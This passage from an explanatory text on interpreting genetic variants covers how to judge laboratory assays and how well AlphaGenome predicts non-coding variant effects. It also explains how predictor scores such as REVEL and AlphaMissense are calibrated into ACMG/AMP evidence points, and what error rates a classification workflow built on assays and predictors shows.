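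### Judging whether an assay fits the prediction

Before counting an assay result for or against a protein predictor, a researcher can check the following:

1. **What the assay measures.** List the kinds of damage that would leave the result unchanged, such as a broken active site in an abundance assay.
2. **Whether it separates the extremes.** Nonsense and synonymous variants should score very differently. In the BRCA1 experiment, all 138 nonsense variants scored below −1.25, and 98.7% of synonymous variants away from splice sites scored above it.
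3. **How repeatable it is.** Use the correlation between runs to work out the highest score that a perfect predictor could expect.
4. **Which known variants it got right.** Count the pathogenic and benign variants separately, and use labels that the assay did not influence. For four well-studied genes, Tejura and colleagues went back to ClinVar's labels from 2018 for this reason. Check too that the labels concern the right condition. Most of the database entries for *CYP2C9*, a gene involved in processing drugs, describe altered responses to medicines, and both assays and predictors did very badly when Livesey and Marsh treated them as disease variants.
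5. **Whether another experiment agrees.** If two sound assays of the same function conflict, neither result should count until someone has explained the difference.
6. **Whether the model has used the data.** Ask the developers if they trained on the assay, or used it to choose between versions of the model.
7. **What each result would mean.** Decide this before looking. Suppose a model predicts that the PTEN variant Gly129Glu, one of the four in the active site, is harmful. Normal abundance in VAMP-seq would not count against that prediction, but normal enzyme activity would.

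## Testing gene regulation predictions against laboratory measurements

The effect of a non-coding variant often depends on the tissue, whereas a missense variant that breaks a protein usually breaks it in every cell that makes the protein. Testing a non-coding variant in the wrong cells can therefore give a normal result even if the variant matters in other cells. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (Weykopf, Bickmore and colleagues, 2026) cites a large screen of two cell lines in which 90% of the variants that affected regulation did so in only one line.

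Researchers also have fewer controls for regulatory DNA. It has no equivalent of the nonsense and synonymous variants used in protein assays, so they rarely know in advance which variants should have an effect.

### What laboratories can measure

The fastest method is the reporter assay. Researchers copy a short stretch of DNA, typically 200 or 300 letters, attach it to a test gene and put both into cells. The amount of RNA from the test gene, divided by the number of DNA copies in the cells, shows how active the stretch is. To test a variant, researchers compare the stretch with and without the changed letter, and they can test thousands of variants at once. But the copied stretch is no longer in its normal place in the genome, so a stretch that the cell normally keeps tightly packed may be active in the assay, and an effect that depends on distant DNA will not appear.

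Studies of natural variation avoid that problem. Researchers measure gene activity in hundreds of people and look for variants, called expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), whose carriers have unusually high or low activity of a particular gene. But people inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect on the gene shows the same association if it sits next to the causal one. A statistical method called fine-mapping estimates how likely each neighbour is to be the cause, but it often can't single one out. Gayoso and colleagues add that eQTL studies have too few carriers to detect the effects of rare variants and cover only a few accessible tissues.

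The most direct test is to edit the letter in a cell's own genome. This works only at a limited number of sites and in cells that tolerate the procedure, and the editing tool may also change nearby letters.

Reporter assays and studies of natural variation can easily disagree. Weykopf and colleagues looked up 17 variants that had changed activity in their reporter assay and that earlier studies had linked to gene activity in human lungs. For 16 of them, the lung data showed some genes changing in the same direction as the reporter and others in the opposite direction. A reporter assay measures only one gene, so it cannot show that a variant raises one gene's activity and lowers another's.

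### AlphaGenome's record

AlphaGenome's 5,930 human tracks cover 11 types of measurement, including gene activity, splicing, how DNA is packed and where transcription factors attach. Avsec and colleagues, who published the model in *Nature* in January 2026, first divided the human and mouse reference genomes into four parts, trained models on three parts and tested them on the fourth. They then trained a set of "teacher" models on all four parts, and a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' combined predictions on DNA with random mutations added. The student takes less than a second per variant, which makes a catalogue on the scale of Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas feasible.

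Avsec and colleagues compared the student with the strongest available competing model on each of 26 tests of variant effects. The student matched or beat the competing model on 25. The exception was a splicing experiment, where a specialist model called Pangolin scored 0.54 and AlphaGenome scored 0.51. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as a user flags more and more variants. The teachers had trained on laboratory measurements of the DNA around the test variants, but not on the effects of the variants themselves, so the overlap is less serious than if they had trained on the test answers.

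AlphaGenome's 25 wins show that it is better than its rivals, but a model can win a test and still do badly on it. One of the 25 tests took missense variants that AlphaMissense classifies as harmless and used predicted splicing faults to find those that ClinVar lists as pathogenic. AlphaGenome scored 0.18, and the next-best model scored 0.16. Percentages can also make an improvement sound larger than it is. Avsec and colleagues report a 25.5% gain over Borzoi, an earlier sequence-to-function model, in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. The average AUROC across tissues rose from 0.75 to 0.80. The percentage looks bigger partly because they adjusted it for the score that guessing would get.

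Outside scientists have disagreed about how much AlphaGenome's record is worth. Xianghua Li of King's College London, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, judged that the model's main achievement was making many kinds of prediction at once, and that it only matched the best existing tools on each kind. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London would treat the results as "promising rather than final" until more groups reproduce them and test the model on tasks fixed in advance. Zimmer (2026) interviewed Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who called AlphaGenome "an engineering marvel", and Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, who saw "no value" in such programs at present. Salzberg objects partly because databases still differ, after 25 years of work, on which splice sites in the human genome are real. Some of the data used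 to train and test models may therefore be wrong.

### Right direction, wrong size

AlphaGenome's results on eQTLs suggest that it predicts the direction of a variant's effect on gene activity better than the size. Avsec and colleagues compared its predictions with the observed effects of 17,675 fine-mapped eQTLs from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in many human tissues. The rank correlation was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when they ignored direction and compared only the sizes of the effects.

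A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Imagine a model that gets the direction right with probability p and knows nothing about size, and suppose that half of the variants raise activity and half lower it. Rank the variants from the largest decrease to the largest increase, and write each rank as a number from 0 to 1. The decreases have an average rank of 0.25 and the increases 0.75, so each group is 0.25 away from the middle on average. Predicted and observed ranks fall on the same side of the middle with probability p, which makes the average product of their distances from it (2p − 1) × 0.25². Dividing by 1/12, the variance of evenly spread ranks, gives

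rank correlation = 0.75 × (2p − 1).

A model that predicted direction correctly 83% of the time would therefore reach a correlation of 0.50 with no information about size, so nearly all of AlphaGenome's 0.50 could come from direction. The correlation rises to 0.73 for the variants with the highest scores, but predicting direction perfectly would give 0.75 on its own, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the model predicts sizes well either.

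The test itself may explain some of the weakness, because estimates of eQTL effects are noisy and including only variants with a detectable effect narrows the range of effect sizes to rank. AlphaGenome did better on variants that change how open the DNA is. The Pearson correlation for these variants was 0.74 when the direction of the effect was included and 0.45 when it was ignored, compared with 0.39 and 0.20 for the eQTLs. For the binding of one transcription factor, though, ignoring direction lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.12.

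For the variant with a score of −0.69, the predicted direction (a decrease) is therefore more reliable than the predicted size (a halving). Knowing the direction can help, for example, in deciding whether a drug should block a gene's product or boost it. The predicted direction is also more reliable when the score is further from zero. With a threshold high enough for the direction to be right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome still covers 41% of the GTEx eQTLs, compared with 19% for Borzoi. Accuracy falls with distance between the variant and the gene, and Avsec and colleagues say that regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters away remains difficult.

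### Finding the variant that matters

Knowing the direction of an effect is useful only once we know which variant has one. AlphaGenome was no better than Borzoi at identifying these variants. Avsec and colleagues tested how well it distinguished fine-mapped eQTLs from other variants at similar distances from the gene, and it had an AUROC of 0.68. Training another model to combine AlphaGenome's different outputs raised this to 0.75.

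AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, improves on this task. The first version was trained mainly on whole tissues and cell lines, and was poor at distinguishing closely related cell types. Gayoso and colleagues added 3,977 tracks from single-cell studies, and in a final stage of training used gene activity profiles from 107 million human cells. A user can supply the profile of cells that were not in the training data instead of naming a cell type. Gayoso and colleagues report that the new version doubles the recall of causal eQTLs in single-cell data at 90% precision.

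*AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome 2 had 30% recall on a test covering 28 types of immune cell, compared with 16% for the first AlphaGenome after extra training on single-cell data. Out of 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would find 300, and it would also flag about 33 variants that aren't causal. The article also says that a measure of how well the model predicts direction rose from 23% to 43%. This may be another recall figure. It can't be simple accuracy, because guessing would be right 50% of the time.

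As with the protein assays, precision depends on the mix of variants in the test. If the test had equal numbers of causal and non-causal variants, the model flagged about 3.3% of the non-causal ones. Among variants that people inherit together, there might be 19 non-causal ones for each causal one. At the same rates, the model would flag 633 non-causal variants for every 300 causal ones, and its precision would be 32%. The "causal" labels come from fine-mapping, so some are probably wrong.

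Both models have impressed researchers who already knew the answer to a problem. Marc Mansour of University College London spent years finding mutations that cause leukaemia by switching on *TAL1*, a gene about 8,000 letters away. AlphaGenome correctly predicted the mutations' effects, which Mansour told Zimmer was "quite mind-blowing". James Lee's team took a year and a half to trace a cause of inflammatory bowel disease, and AlphaGenome 2 reproduced the key finding in half an hour, according to 文婷. These cases show that the models can work on difficult problems, but they are weak evidence of how often the models succeed, because nobody picks a failure as a demonstration. Mansour now uses AlphaGenome in cancer research and still checks its predictions in the laboratory.

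### Tests by other groups

Weykopf and colleagues tested 4,894 variants associated with severe COVID-19. They put both versions of each variant into a lung cancer cell line, each within a 170-letter stretch of DNA, and measured the activity of each stretch with a reporter assay. At least one version was active for 166 variants, and the two versions differed in activity for 29 of those.

AlphaGenome predicted a strong effect on at least one kind of measurement for 18 of these 29 variants (62%) and for 64 of the 137 variants whose two versions did not differ detectably (47%). A researcher who followed up all 82 variants with a predicted strong effect would find a detectable difference in 22% of them, compared with 17% for variants picked at random from the 166. With so few variants, this small advantage could be due to chance.

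The results depended on which output the team used. Predictions of RNA barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.52. Other outputs, such as how open the DNA is, did better, and Weykopf and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75. These outputs flagged only nine of the 29 variants but had the direction right for all nine, which would happen by chance once in 512 attempts. This result somewhat overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because the team had excluded those for RNA and transcription factor binding after seeing that they matched the assay poorly.

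The poor result for RNA may not mean that AlphaGenome's predictions are wrong. AlphaGenome predicts the RNA that a cell makes from its own genes, while the assay measures RNA from a test gene. Only six of the 29 variants lay in DNA that earlier experiments had found to be open or chemically marked as active in these cells. Some of the others may have no effect at their normal location in the genome, and a correct prediction of no effect would then count as a miss.

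*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (Salomon, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test in neurons grown from stem cells. Of 38,968 comparisons between versions of a variant, 1,018 (2.6%) showed a significant difference. AlphaGenome's AUROC was about 0.58. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.034, compared with 0.026 for guessing, so its top candidates would almost all be variants with no detectable effect.

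But this test did not show AlphaGenome at its best, because Salomon and colleagues averaged its predictions over every cell type and every kind of measurement, although the experiment used only neurons. A smaller model trained on the openness of DNA in these neurons had a similar AUROC but a precision-recall score of 0.064, nearly twice AlphaGenome's. AlphaGenome also did better on stretches of DNA with more activity to change. Its AUROC was about 0.55 in the least active quarter and 0.72 in the most active quarter.

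The team then trained a new model on its own measurements, using AlphaGenome's internal representation of the DNA as input. The new model reached an AUROC of 0.78 on variants held out from training. AlphaGenome's representation therefore contains useful information that its standard scores, averaged in this way, do not capture. The new model may have learned how neurons regulate genes, how this assay behaves, or both, and only a different kind of experiment on neurons could distinguish these possibilities.

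AlphaGenome does considerably better on reporter assays when researchers match the prediction to the cell. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of the same mutations in a liver cell line and a blood cell line, across 128 stretches of regulatory DNA. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.532 with a mutation's average effect in the two lines, and a noticeably weaker correlation of 0.398 with the difference in its effect between them. AlphaGenome beat the other models in the comparison on both measures.

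Splicing is one of AlphaGenome's strengths, though specialist models can still compete with it. On 590,104 mutations in 466 genes, Bjerregaard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.621 for AlphaGenome and 0.674 for SpliceAI, a model from 2019. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* (Robson and Ioannidis, 2026) tested models on non-coding variants from ClinVar. On a scale where 100 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 93.17, and a combination of Pangolin and another older model scored 95.13. High scores are easier to reach on this test because most of its pathogenic variants are at splice sites and most of its benign ones are elsewhere in introns. A baseline that used only each variant's type scored 76.74. Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of genome-wide models.

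Reporter assays and databases don't establish whether a DNA change has its predicted effect in a living cell's own genome. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, tested this for *RHD*, the gene that makes a person's blood Rh-positive or Rh-negative. They used AlphaGenome to scan the gene and its surroundings for changes predicted to reduce its activity, then edited two sites near the start of the gene in a blood cell line. Both edits lowered RNA levels. The edit with the stronger predicted effect lowered them more and also clearly reduced Rh protein on the cells' surface.

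This study tested the prediction further along the chain of effects than any reporter assay could, but on very few variants. With only two sites, a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. Editing the higher-scoring site also changed nearby letters, and AlphaGenome predicted that these changes would lower activity too, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the intended change contributed. Liu and colleagues did not edit any site where AlphaGenome predicted no effect or an increase.

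The Wellcome Sanger Institute may have run the largest outside test so far. Ben Lehner, who leads a genomics group there and has some research funding from Google DeepMind, told the Science Media Centre that the institute had tried AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments. He said the model performed "very well" but was "far from perfect", and that the most important challenge is to produce better data for training the next models.

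### Predicting differences between people

All of these tests score variants against a single reference genome, usually one at a time. A doctor would want to know how a gene's activity differs between patients, who carry millions of variants in different combinations. In 2023, researchers gave earlier models, including Enformer, the DNA sequences of individual people and compared the predictions with the activity of those people's genes. For many genes, the people whom the models predicted would have more RNA actually had less.

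Those models were good at telling active genes from inactive ones. They had learned from a reference genome, which contains many examples of how one gene differs from another but none of how the same gene differs between people. Errors of direction don't average out across patients. If a gene's activity depends mainly on one common variant, and the model is wrong about whether that variant raises or lowers it, the model will rank people by that activity in reverse order. A model that was right about 80% of such variants would reverse the ranking for one in five of these genes.

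Avsec and colleagues call this a known weakness of sequence-based models and had not yet tested AlphaGenome for it when they published. Its better predictions of the direction of single-variant effects suggest it should make the mistake less often than Enformer or Borzoi, but a direct test is needed to confirm this.

Combinations of variants are also hard to predict, because one variant can alter the effect of another. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared the effects of the same mutation on two versions of a stretch of DNA that differed by one letter. The correlation between AlphaGenome's predictions of how the effect changed and the measured changes was only 0.260. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since most effects add up. Leaving out the predicted interactions lowered AlphaGenome's overall correlation only from 0.528 to 0.521, and nine of the 16 pairs of neighbouring variants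 that Weykopf and colleagues examined were roughly additive. Mistakes about individual variants are probably the bigger obstacle. Katie Pollard, whose group built CardioAkita, told Zimmer that predicting the combined effect of a patient's variants is "a much, much harder problem", and that health care needs a solution to it.

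## Turning a model's score into a stated strength of evidence

A clinical laboratory classifying a patient's variant will usually find a predictor's score for it and may also find an assay result. The laboratory has to decide how much each should count. The score can be misleading, because 0.8 looks like an 80% chance that the variant causes disease. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) worked out what the scores of 13 predictors mean for rare missense variants in disease genes. For REVEL, which combines the scores of other predictors, they could be confident only that the probability of a variant causing disease was at least 21% at a score of 0.773 and at least 61% at 0.932.

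Calibration is the step that attaches a probability to a score. A researcher takes variants with known labels, picks out those with scores near 0.8, and counts how many are pathogenic. That count is not yet the answer, because databases such as ClinVar contain a larger share of pathogenic variants than the population does. Researchers therefore calculate a likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the mix:

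likelihood ratio = share of pathogenic variants with this score ÷ share of benign variants with this score

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 30% of pathogenic variants and 3% of benign ones score close to 0.8, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If one variant in ten is pathogenic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9, and the score raises them to 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. If half the variants are pathogenic, the same score gives a probability of 91%. A score can therefore be converted to a probability only for a specified group of variants.

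### What a point is worth

The 2015 ACMG/AMP guidelines describe evidence in words such as "supporting" and "strong". Researchers later found that most of the rules for combining these words fit a simple formula. They assumed a 10% prior, which is the chance that a variant is pathogenic before considering the evidence, and a likelihood ratio of 350 for very strong evidence. The ratio for each lower level is the square root of the one above it, which gives 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.3 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting. The formula disagreed with the guidelines on two combinations. It rated one "likely pathogenic" combination as "pathogenic" and one "pathogenic" combination as only "likely pathogenic".

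*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) converted this formula into points. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, with a minus sign for evidence that a variant is benign. Adding points is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, and each point multiplies the odds by 350^(1/8), or about 2.08. For a total of n points,

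odds = (1/9) × 2.08ⁿ.

For example, the variant in the boy with developmental delay from the British meeting first had one moderate and two supporting criteria, or 4 points. Since 2.08⁴ is about 18.7, the odds that it was pathogenic were 18.7 ÷ 9, or about 2.08 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A second moderate criterion brought the total to 6 points and the odds to 81 ÷ 9, or 9 to 1. That is a probability of 90%, so the variant became likely pathogenic. ClinGen has since reduced absence from population databases from moderate to supporting evidence, as Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*. On the same facts, the boy's variant would now have 5 points, a probability of about 81%, and would be uncertain again.

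A single point against pathogenicity lowers the odds that a variant is harmful to 1 ÷ (9 × 2.08), or about 5%, and the points system already calls such a variant likely benign. It takes six points to reach "likely pathogenic" and only one to reach "likely benign" because a variant with no evidence starts with a 90% prior probability of being harmless.

The table shows how much depends on that starting assumption:

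| Points | Label | Probability of being pathogenic (10% prior) | Same points (50% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Likely benign | 5% | 32% |
| 0 | Uncertain | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | Uncertain | 67% | 95% |
| 6 | Likely pathogenic | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | Pathogenic | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The 2020 paper acknowledges that the system restricts priors to a narrow range. Some laboratories are more cautious about weak benign evidence. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, for example, treats a score of −1 as uncertain and starts "likely benign" at −2, which is closer to the original requirement for two supporting criteria. The choice of system changes a modest number of labels. When *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants already classified under the original rules, 299 (4.5%) changed class, including 61 that went from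 uncertain to likely benign and 43 that went from pathogenic to uncertain.

### One set of thresholds for every gene

To work out how many points to assign to a predictor's score, Pejaver and colleagues collected 11,834 labelled missense variants from 1,914 genes, excluding those known to be in the predictors' training data. They estimated the prior by comparing known pathogenic variants with rare variants in gnomAD, and found that 4.41% of the rare variants in disease genes are pathogenic. At this prior, each point has to multiply the odds of pathogenicity by 2.41 for six points to reach a 90% probability, compared with 2.08 at a prior of 10%.

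For each possible score, they took the labelled variants with the closest scores, at least 100 at a time, and calculated the probability within that group. Averaging over everything above a threshold would have been simpler, but a variant just over the line would then have received credit for the much more convincing variants far above it. They also set each threshold using the cautious end of a confidence interval. For REVEL, the results were:

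| REVEL score | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.932 and above | Strong, pathogenic | 4 |
| 0.773 to 0.932 | Moderate, pathogenic | 2 |
| 0.644 to 0.773 | Supporting, pathogenic | 1 |
| 0.290 to 0.644 | None | 0 |
| 0.183 to 0.290 | Supporting, benign | −1 |
| 0.016 to 0.183 | Moderate, benign | −2 |
| 0.016 and below | Strong or very strong, benign | −4 or −8 |

Four of the 13 predictors reached the strong level of evidence for pathogenic variants. On 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar over the following year, their scores in the strong range had likelihood ratios of 39 to 57, above the 33.5 required for that level.

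The cut-offs that developers recommended did much worse. CADD's developers suggested treating scores of 20 or more as damaging, but scores close to 20 were about six times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones, so a laboratory that counted a score of 20 as evidence of harm should have counted it as evidence that the variant was benign. The cut-off also flagged 65% of the rare gnomAD variants, of which only about 4% should be pathogenic. Some laboratories required CADD, SIFT and PolyPhen-2 to agree as a precaution, but at the developers' cut-offs no combination of the three reached even the supporting level of evidence.

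Under the ClinGen recommendations that came out of this work, a predictor can contribute up to 4 points towards "pathogenic", where the 2015 guidelines allowed only 1. Four points still leave a variant uncertain, so a predictor alone is not enough to classify a variant as pathogenic. Laboratories should choose one predictor before they see any scores, because anyone who consults 13 can probably find one that supports the answer they expect. The predictor and the criterion for important regions of a protein can together contribute at most 4 points, since predictors already take into account which regions matter.

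The benign side has less protection against classifying a variant from a predictor alone. A REVEL score below 0.183 is worth −2 points or lower, which is enough for "likely benign" with no other evidence. Pejaver and colleagues write that predictors alone cannot classify a variant, yet their suggestions for fitting moderate benign evidence into the old rules would allow it.

### Why some genes need their own thresholds

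*MSH2* is a gene in which damaging variants raise the risk of bowel and several other cancers. REVEL's scores are high across the whole gene, so the genome-wide thresholds gave pathogenic points to variants known to be benign. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) set new thresholds using variants from *MSH2* alone, and the share of known variants that received evidence in the right direction rose from 53% to 93%. The genome-wide thresholds were right on average, but an average over all genes hides such differences, as *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) had pointed out.

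The prior also varies between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated it for 648 genes and found a range from nearly 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18.7, which is worth 4 points in the original system, would give a probability of about 50% in a gene with the median prior and 90% in the gene with the highest. The prior varies within genes too. In the parts of BRCA1 that Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues studied, 42% of the missense variants at positions buried inside the folded protein impaired its function, compared with 7% at exposed positions.

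Calibrating every gene separately is difficult because labels are scarce and unevenly distributed, as Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI for Biologists*. Chen and colleagues had enough labels to calibrate at least one predictor for 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease. In these genes, REVEL could provide evidence on 76% of possible missense variants, up from 64% with genome-wide thresholds.

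For more than 2,600 other genes, they pooled protein domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit) that had similar distributions of a predictor's scores. This worked less well because, although more benign variants received benign points, the share of pathogenic variants given pathogenic points fell by 11.4 percentage points and the share wrongly given benign points rose by 3.2 percentage points.

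These comparisons use ClinVar labels, many of which are based partly on predictors. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at variants that expert panels could classify without computer predictions. Thresholds for individual genes did at least as well as the genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. The pooled thresholds did better than the genome-wide ones in only 7 of 14, so their advantage is unproven.

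### Classifying variants with assays and predictors alone

Tejura and colleagues asked how many variants a laboratory could classify using nothing except assay results and predictor scores. Their workflow, which covers 40 genes, leaves out family histories, symptoms and population frequencies:

1. Convert each assay result into points, using known variants in the same gene.
2. Convert the predictor's score into points, using thresholds specific to the gene where possible (eight genes) and genome-wide thresholds elsewhere.
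3. Remove variants for which two assays conflict, variants likely to alter splicing, and variants that the predictor trained on.
4. Add the points and read off the class.

The usual way to calibrate an assay, which Brnich and colleagues set out for ClinGen, divides results into "normal" and "abnormal" and gives every result in a category the same weight. The consortium's new method gives more points to more extreme results. With this method, the direction of the evidence agreed with ClinVar for 97.9% of known variants, up from 93.6%, but the share of uncertain variants for which the assay provided no evidence rose from 6.8% to 20.3%.

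With REVEL as the predictor, the workflow classified 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants (75%), 11,184 as benign or likely benign and 951 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. All 951 had assay evidence, and 18% of them had no predictor evidence. Only 8% of the benign classifications relied on the predictor alone.

The other 3,980 variants stayed uncertain. More than half lacked assay evidence, predictor evidence or both. For about a third, the two kinds of evidence conflicted and often cancelled out. For the rest, the two agreed but were too weak to change the class. Of all 3,980 variants, 698 had 4 or 5 points, so one more piece of evidence, such as an affected relative with the same variant, might be enough to reclassify each as likely pathogenic.

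Tejura and colleagues also applied the workflow to 90,530 possible variants that were not in ClinVar or gnomAD, and could classify 62% of them. If a patient is later found to have one of the classified variants, the laboratory could use that classification instead of reporting an uncertain result.

### How often the workflow is wrong

To check the workflow, the consortium ran it on 10,228 variants that ClinVar already listed as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. The workflow gave the same classification for 69% of the variants and the opposite classification for 67 variants (0.66%). It classified the remaining 30% as uncertain, because their original labels had depended on evidence that the workflow does not use. A laboratory that relied only on assays and predictors would therefore lose many diagnoses that it can make today.

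The total behind the 0.66% includes variants that revert to uncertain, which can't be discordant. Among the variants that received a definite answer, 67 of about 7,150 (0.94%) disagreed with ClinVar.

The direction of the errors matters more. Of the 67 discordant variants, 62 were pathogenic variants that the workflow called benign. A person with one of these might miss out on screening or preventive treatment. A variant needs one point to be called likely benign and six to be called likely pathogenic, so the imbalance is not surprising.

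The error rate among the 11,184 new benign classifications is hard to estimate. Fewer of the uncertain variants are likely to be pathogenic, so there are fewer chances to call a harmful variant benign. But experts could not classify these variants, and the workflow may also be less accurate on them. If 1% of the benign classifications are wrong, about 110 harmful variants have been labeled benign, and at 5% the number is about 560.

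Tejura and colleagues are most worried about benign classifications that rest on a single point of weak evidence. They calculated how poor an assay could be and still provide that point. Suppose an assay gives a normal result for 90% of benign variants but detects only 57% of pathogenic ones. A normal result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.43 ÷ 0.90, or 0.48, which is just low enough to count as one point. About 5% of the variants with normal results would be pathogenic if the prior were 10%, and 32% if it were 50%. They recommend using such classifications with caution and looking for other evidence.

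The comparison with ClinVar may also make the workflow look better than it is, because predictors contributed to many of ClinVar's labels and the consortium used those labels to calibrate the evidence. For a stricter check, the consortium used the ClinGen Evidence Repository, where expert panels record all the evidence behind each classification. It found 351 variants with definite classifications and assay data, removed the assay and predictor evidence from each record, and classified the variants again. The remaining evidence was enough to give 194 of them, in 11 genes, a definite label.

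After excluding variants that REVEL had trained on, the consortium could test 179 of the 194. Four were discordant, a rate of 2.23%. With MutPred2, another predictor, the rate was 2.86%, but that was only one variant out of 35. Both rates are more than three times the 0.66% found with ClinVar, though four in 179 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 5.6%.

The mix of variants may explain part of the difference. Of the 194 variants, 175 were pathogenic, so they mainly tested for the workflow's most common mistake. If half of the ClinVar variants were pathogenic, the 62 errors among them would be a rate of 1.2% rather than 0.66%. The stricter check is also too small to show whether the new calibration is better. With the older methods, the rate was 1.69%, or three variants instead of four.

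### Whether the points can be added

Adding assay points to predictor points assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the variant is pathogenic. This means that among pathogenic variants, the predictor should be no more likely to miss the ones the assay misses than the ones the assay catches, and the same should hold for false alarms among benign variants.

Suppose an assay and a predictor each miss 20% of pathogenic variants and clear 90% of benign ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will clear 4% of pathogenic variants and 81% of benign ones. Starting from a 10% prior, a variant that both have cleared has a 0.5% chance of being pathogenic. If the predictor instead misses half of the pathogenic variants that the assay misses, both will clear 10% of pathogenic variants, and the chance rises to 1.4%. The points would be the same in both cases, but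 the risk would be about two and a half times as high in the second.

Assays and predictors do share some mistakes. For example, many assays and missense predictors fail to detect splicing faults, so the workflow removes variants likely to cause them.

The overlap is hard to measure because two good measures of the same thing should be correlated even if their errors are unrelated. Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues compared AlphaMissense with a multiplexed assay for 1,638 missense variants in *BRCA1* and found a correlation of −0.67 (negative because low assay scores mean damage). Unrelated errors could still produce a correlation of that size if each measure had a correlation of 0.82 with whether a variant is pathogenic, since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. Measuring the overlap requires the correlations among pathogenic variants alone and among benign variants alone, which can't be worked out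 from the correlation across all variants.

The workflow's results are a more direct test, because they show how often the added points lead to the wrong class. A "likely" label allows up to a 10% chance of error, and the observed error rates were about 1% against ClinVar and 2% against the expert panels. The two sources also disagreed about roughly 1,300 of the variants that stayed uncertain, so they are not duplicates. Any dependence therefore seems too small to make the classification of well-studied variants unreliable. But a low overall error rate does not show that a total of 6 points corresponds to a 90% probability, because that rate includes many variants with much more extreme totals.

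Independence will be harder to defend as developers train predictors on more kinds of data. Kayaalp and colleagues warn that a laboratory can count the same evidence twice if a predictor has already used it. AlphaMissense, for example, learned partly from how common variants are in human populations, and laboratories count population frequency separately. Kayaalp and colleagues designed their own predictor, FuncVEP, to avoid this problem, but they trained it on laboratory experiments, which the guidelines also count separately. A laboratory that added FuncVEP's points to those from an assay in FuncVEP's training data would count that assay twice.

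### AlphaMissense and the curators

AlphaMissense's developers sort variants into likely benign, ambiguous and likely pathogenic, labels that anyone used to clinical reports could easily mistake for clinical classifications. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* (Kurtovic-Kozaric, Delalic and colleagues, 2024) compared these labels with expert curators' classifications of 5,845 missense variants in 59 genes, most of them linked to nerve and muscle disorders. The labels matched the curators' classifications for only 1,887 variants, or 32%.

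Most of the disagreement came from variants that the curators had left uncertain. They put 70% of the variants in that class, whereas AlphaMissense classified only 9% as ambiguous and 66% as pathogenic. For the 1,760 variants that the curators classified as pathogenic or benign, AlphaMissense gave the same classification 84% of the time. Among those it did not classify as ambiguous, it correctly identified 92% of the pathogenic variants and 78% of the benign ones. The 78% figure is less reliable because the curators had classified only 184 variants as benign.

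The curated classifications are not a neutral standard, because the curators consulted REVEL and other predictors, and Genomenon employees wrote the study that evaluates AlphaMissense against their own company's classifications. A confident prediction may also turn out to be correct for a variant that the curators left uncertain. The comparison therefore can't show how many of AlphaMissense's extra pathogenic calls are wrong, but it shows that AlphaMissense's labels can't simply replace clinical ones.

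Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues tested those labels on the *BRCA1* data, using abnormal assay results as a stand-in for pathogenicity and calculating likelihood ratios at the developers' cut-offs. A "benign" call was strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/24. A "pathogenic" call had a likelihood ratio of only 4.2, or about 2 points. That raises a 10% prior probability to about 32%, far below the 90% that doctors expect from "likely pathogenic". Moving the cut-offs to 0.65 and 0.75 made the two kinds of call about equally informative and reduced the share of variants without evidence from 12% to 5%.

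Calibrated scores fit into clinical classification much better. When Kayaalp and colleagues converted AlphaMissense's scores into points and added two other criteria, the results agreed with 83% of clinical labels and left 11% of variants in the middle of the uncertain range. Replacing REVEL with AlphaMissense in the consortium's workflow raised the share of uncertain variants resolved from 75% to 79%, but it also raised discordance with ClinVar from 0.66% to 1.14%. Some of the increase in discordance may come from circularity, which favours REVEL in any test against ClinVar.

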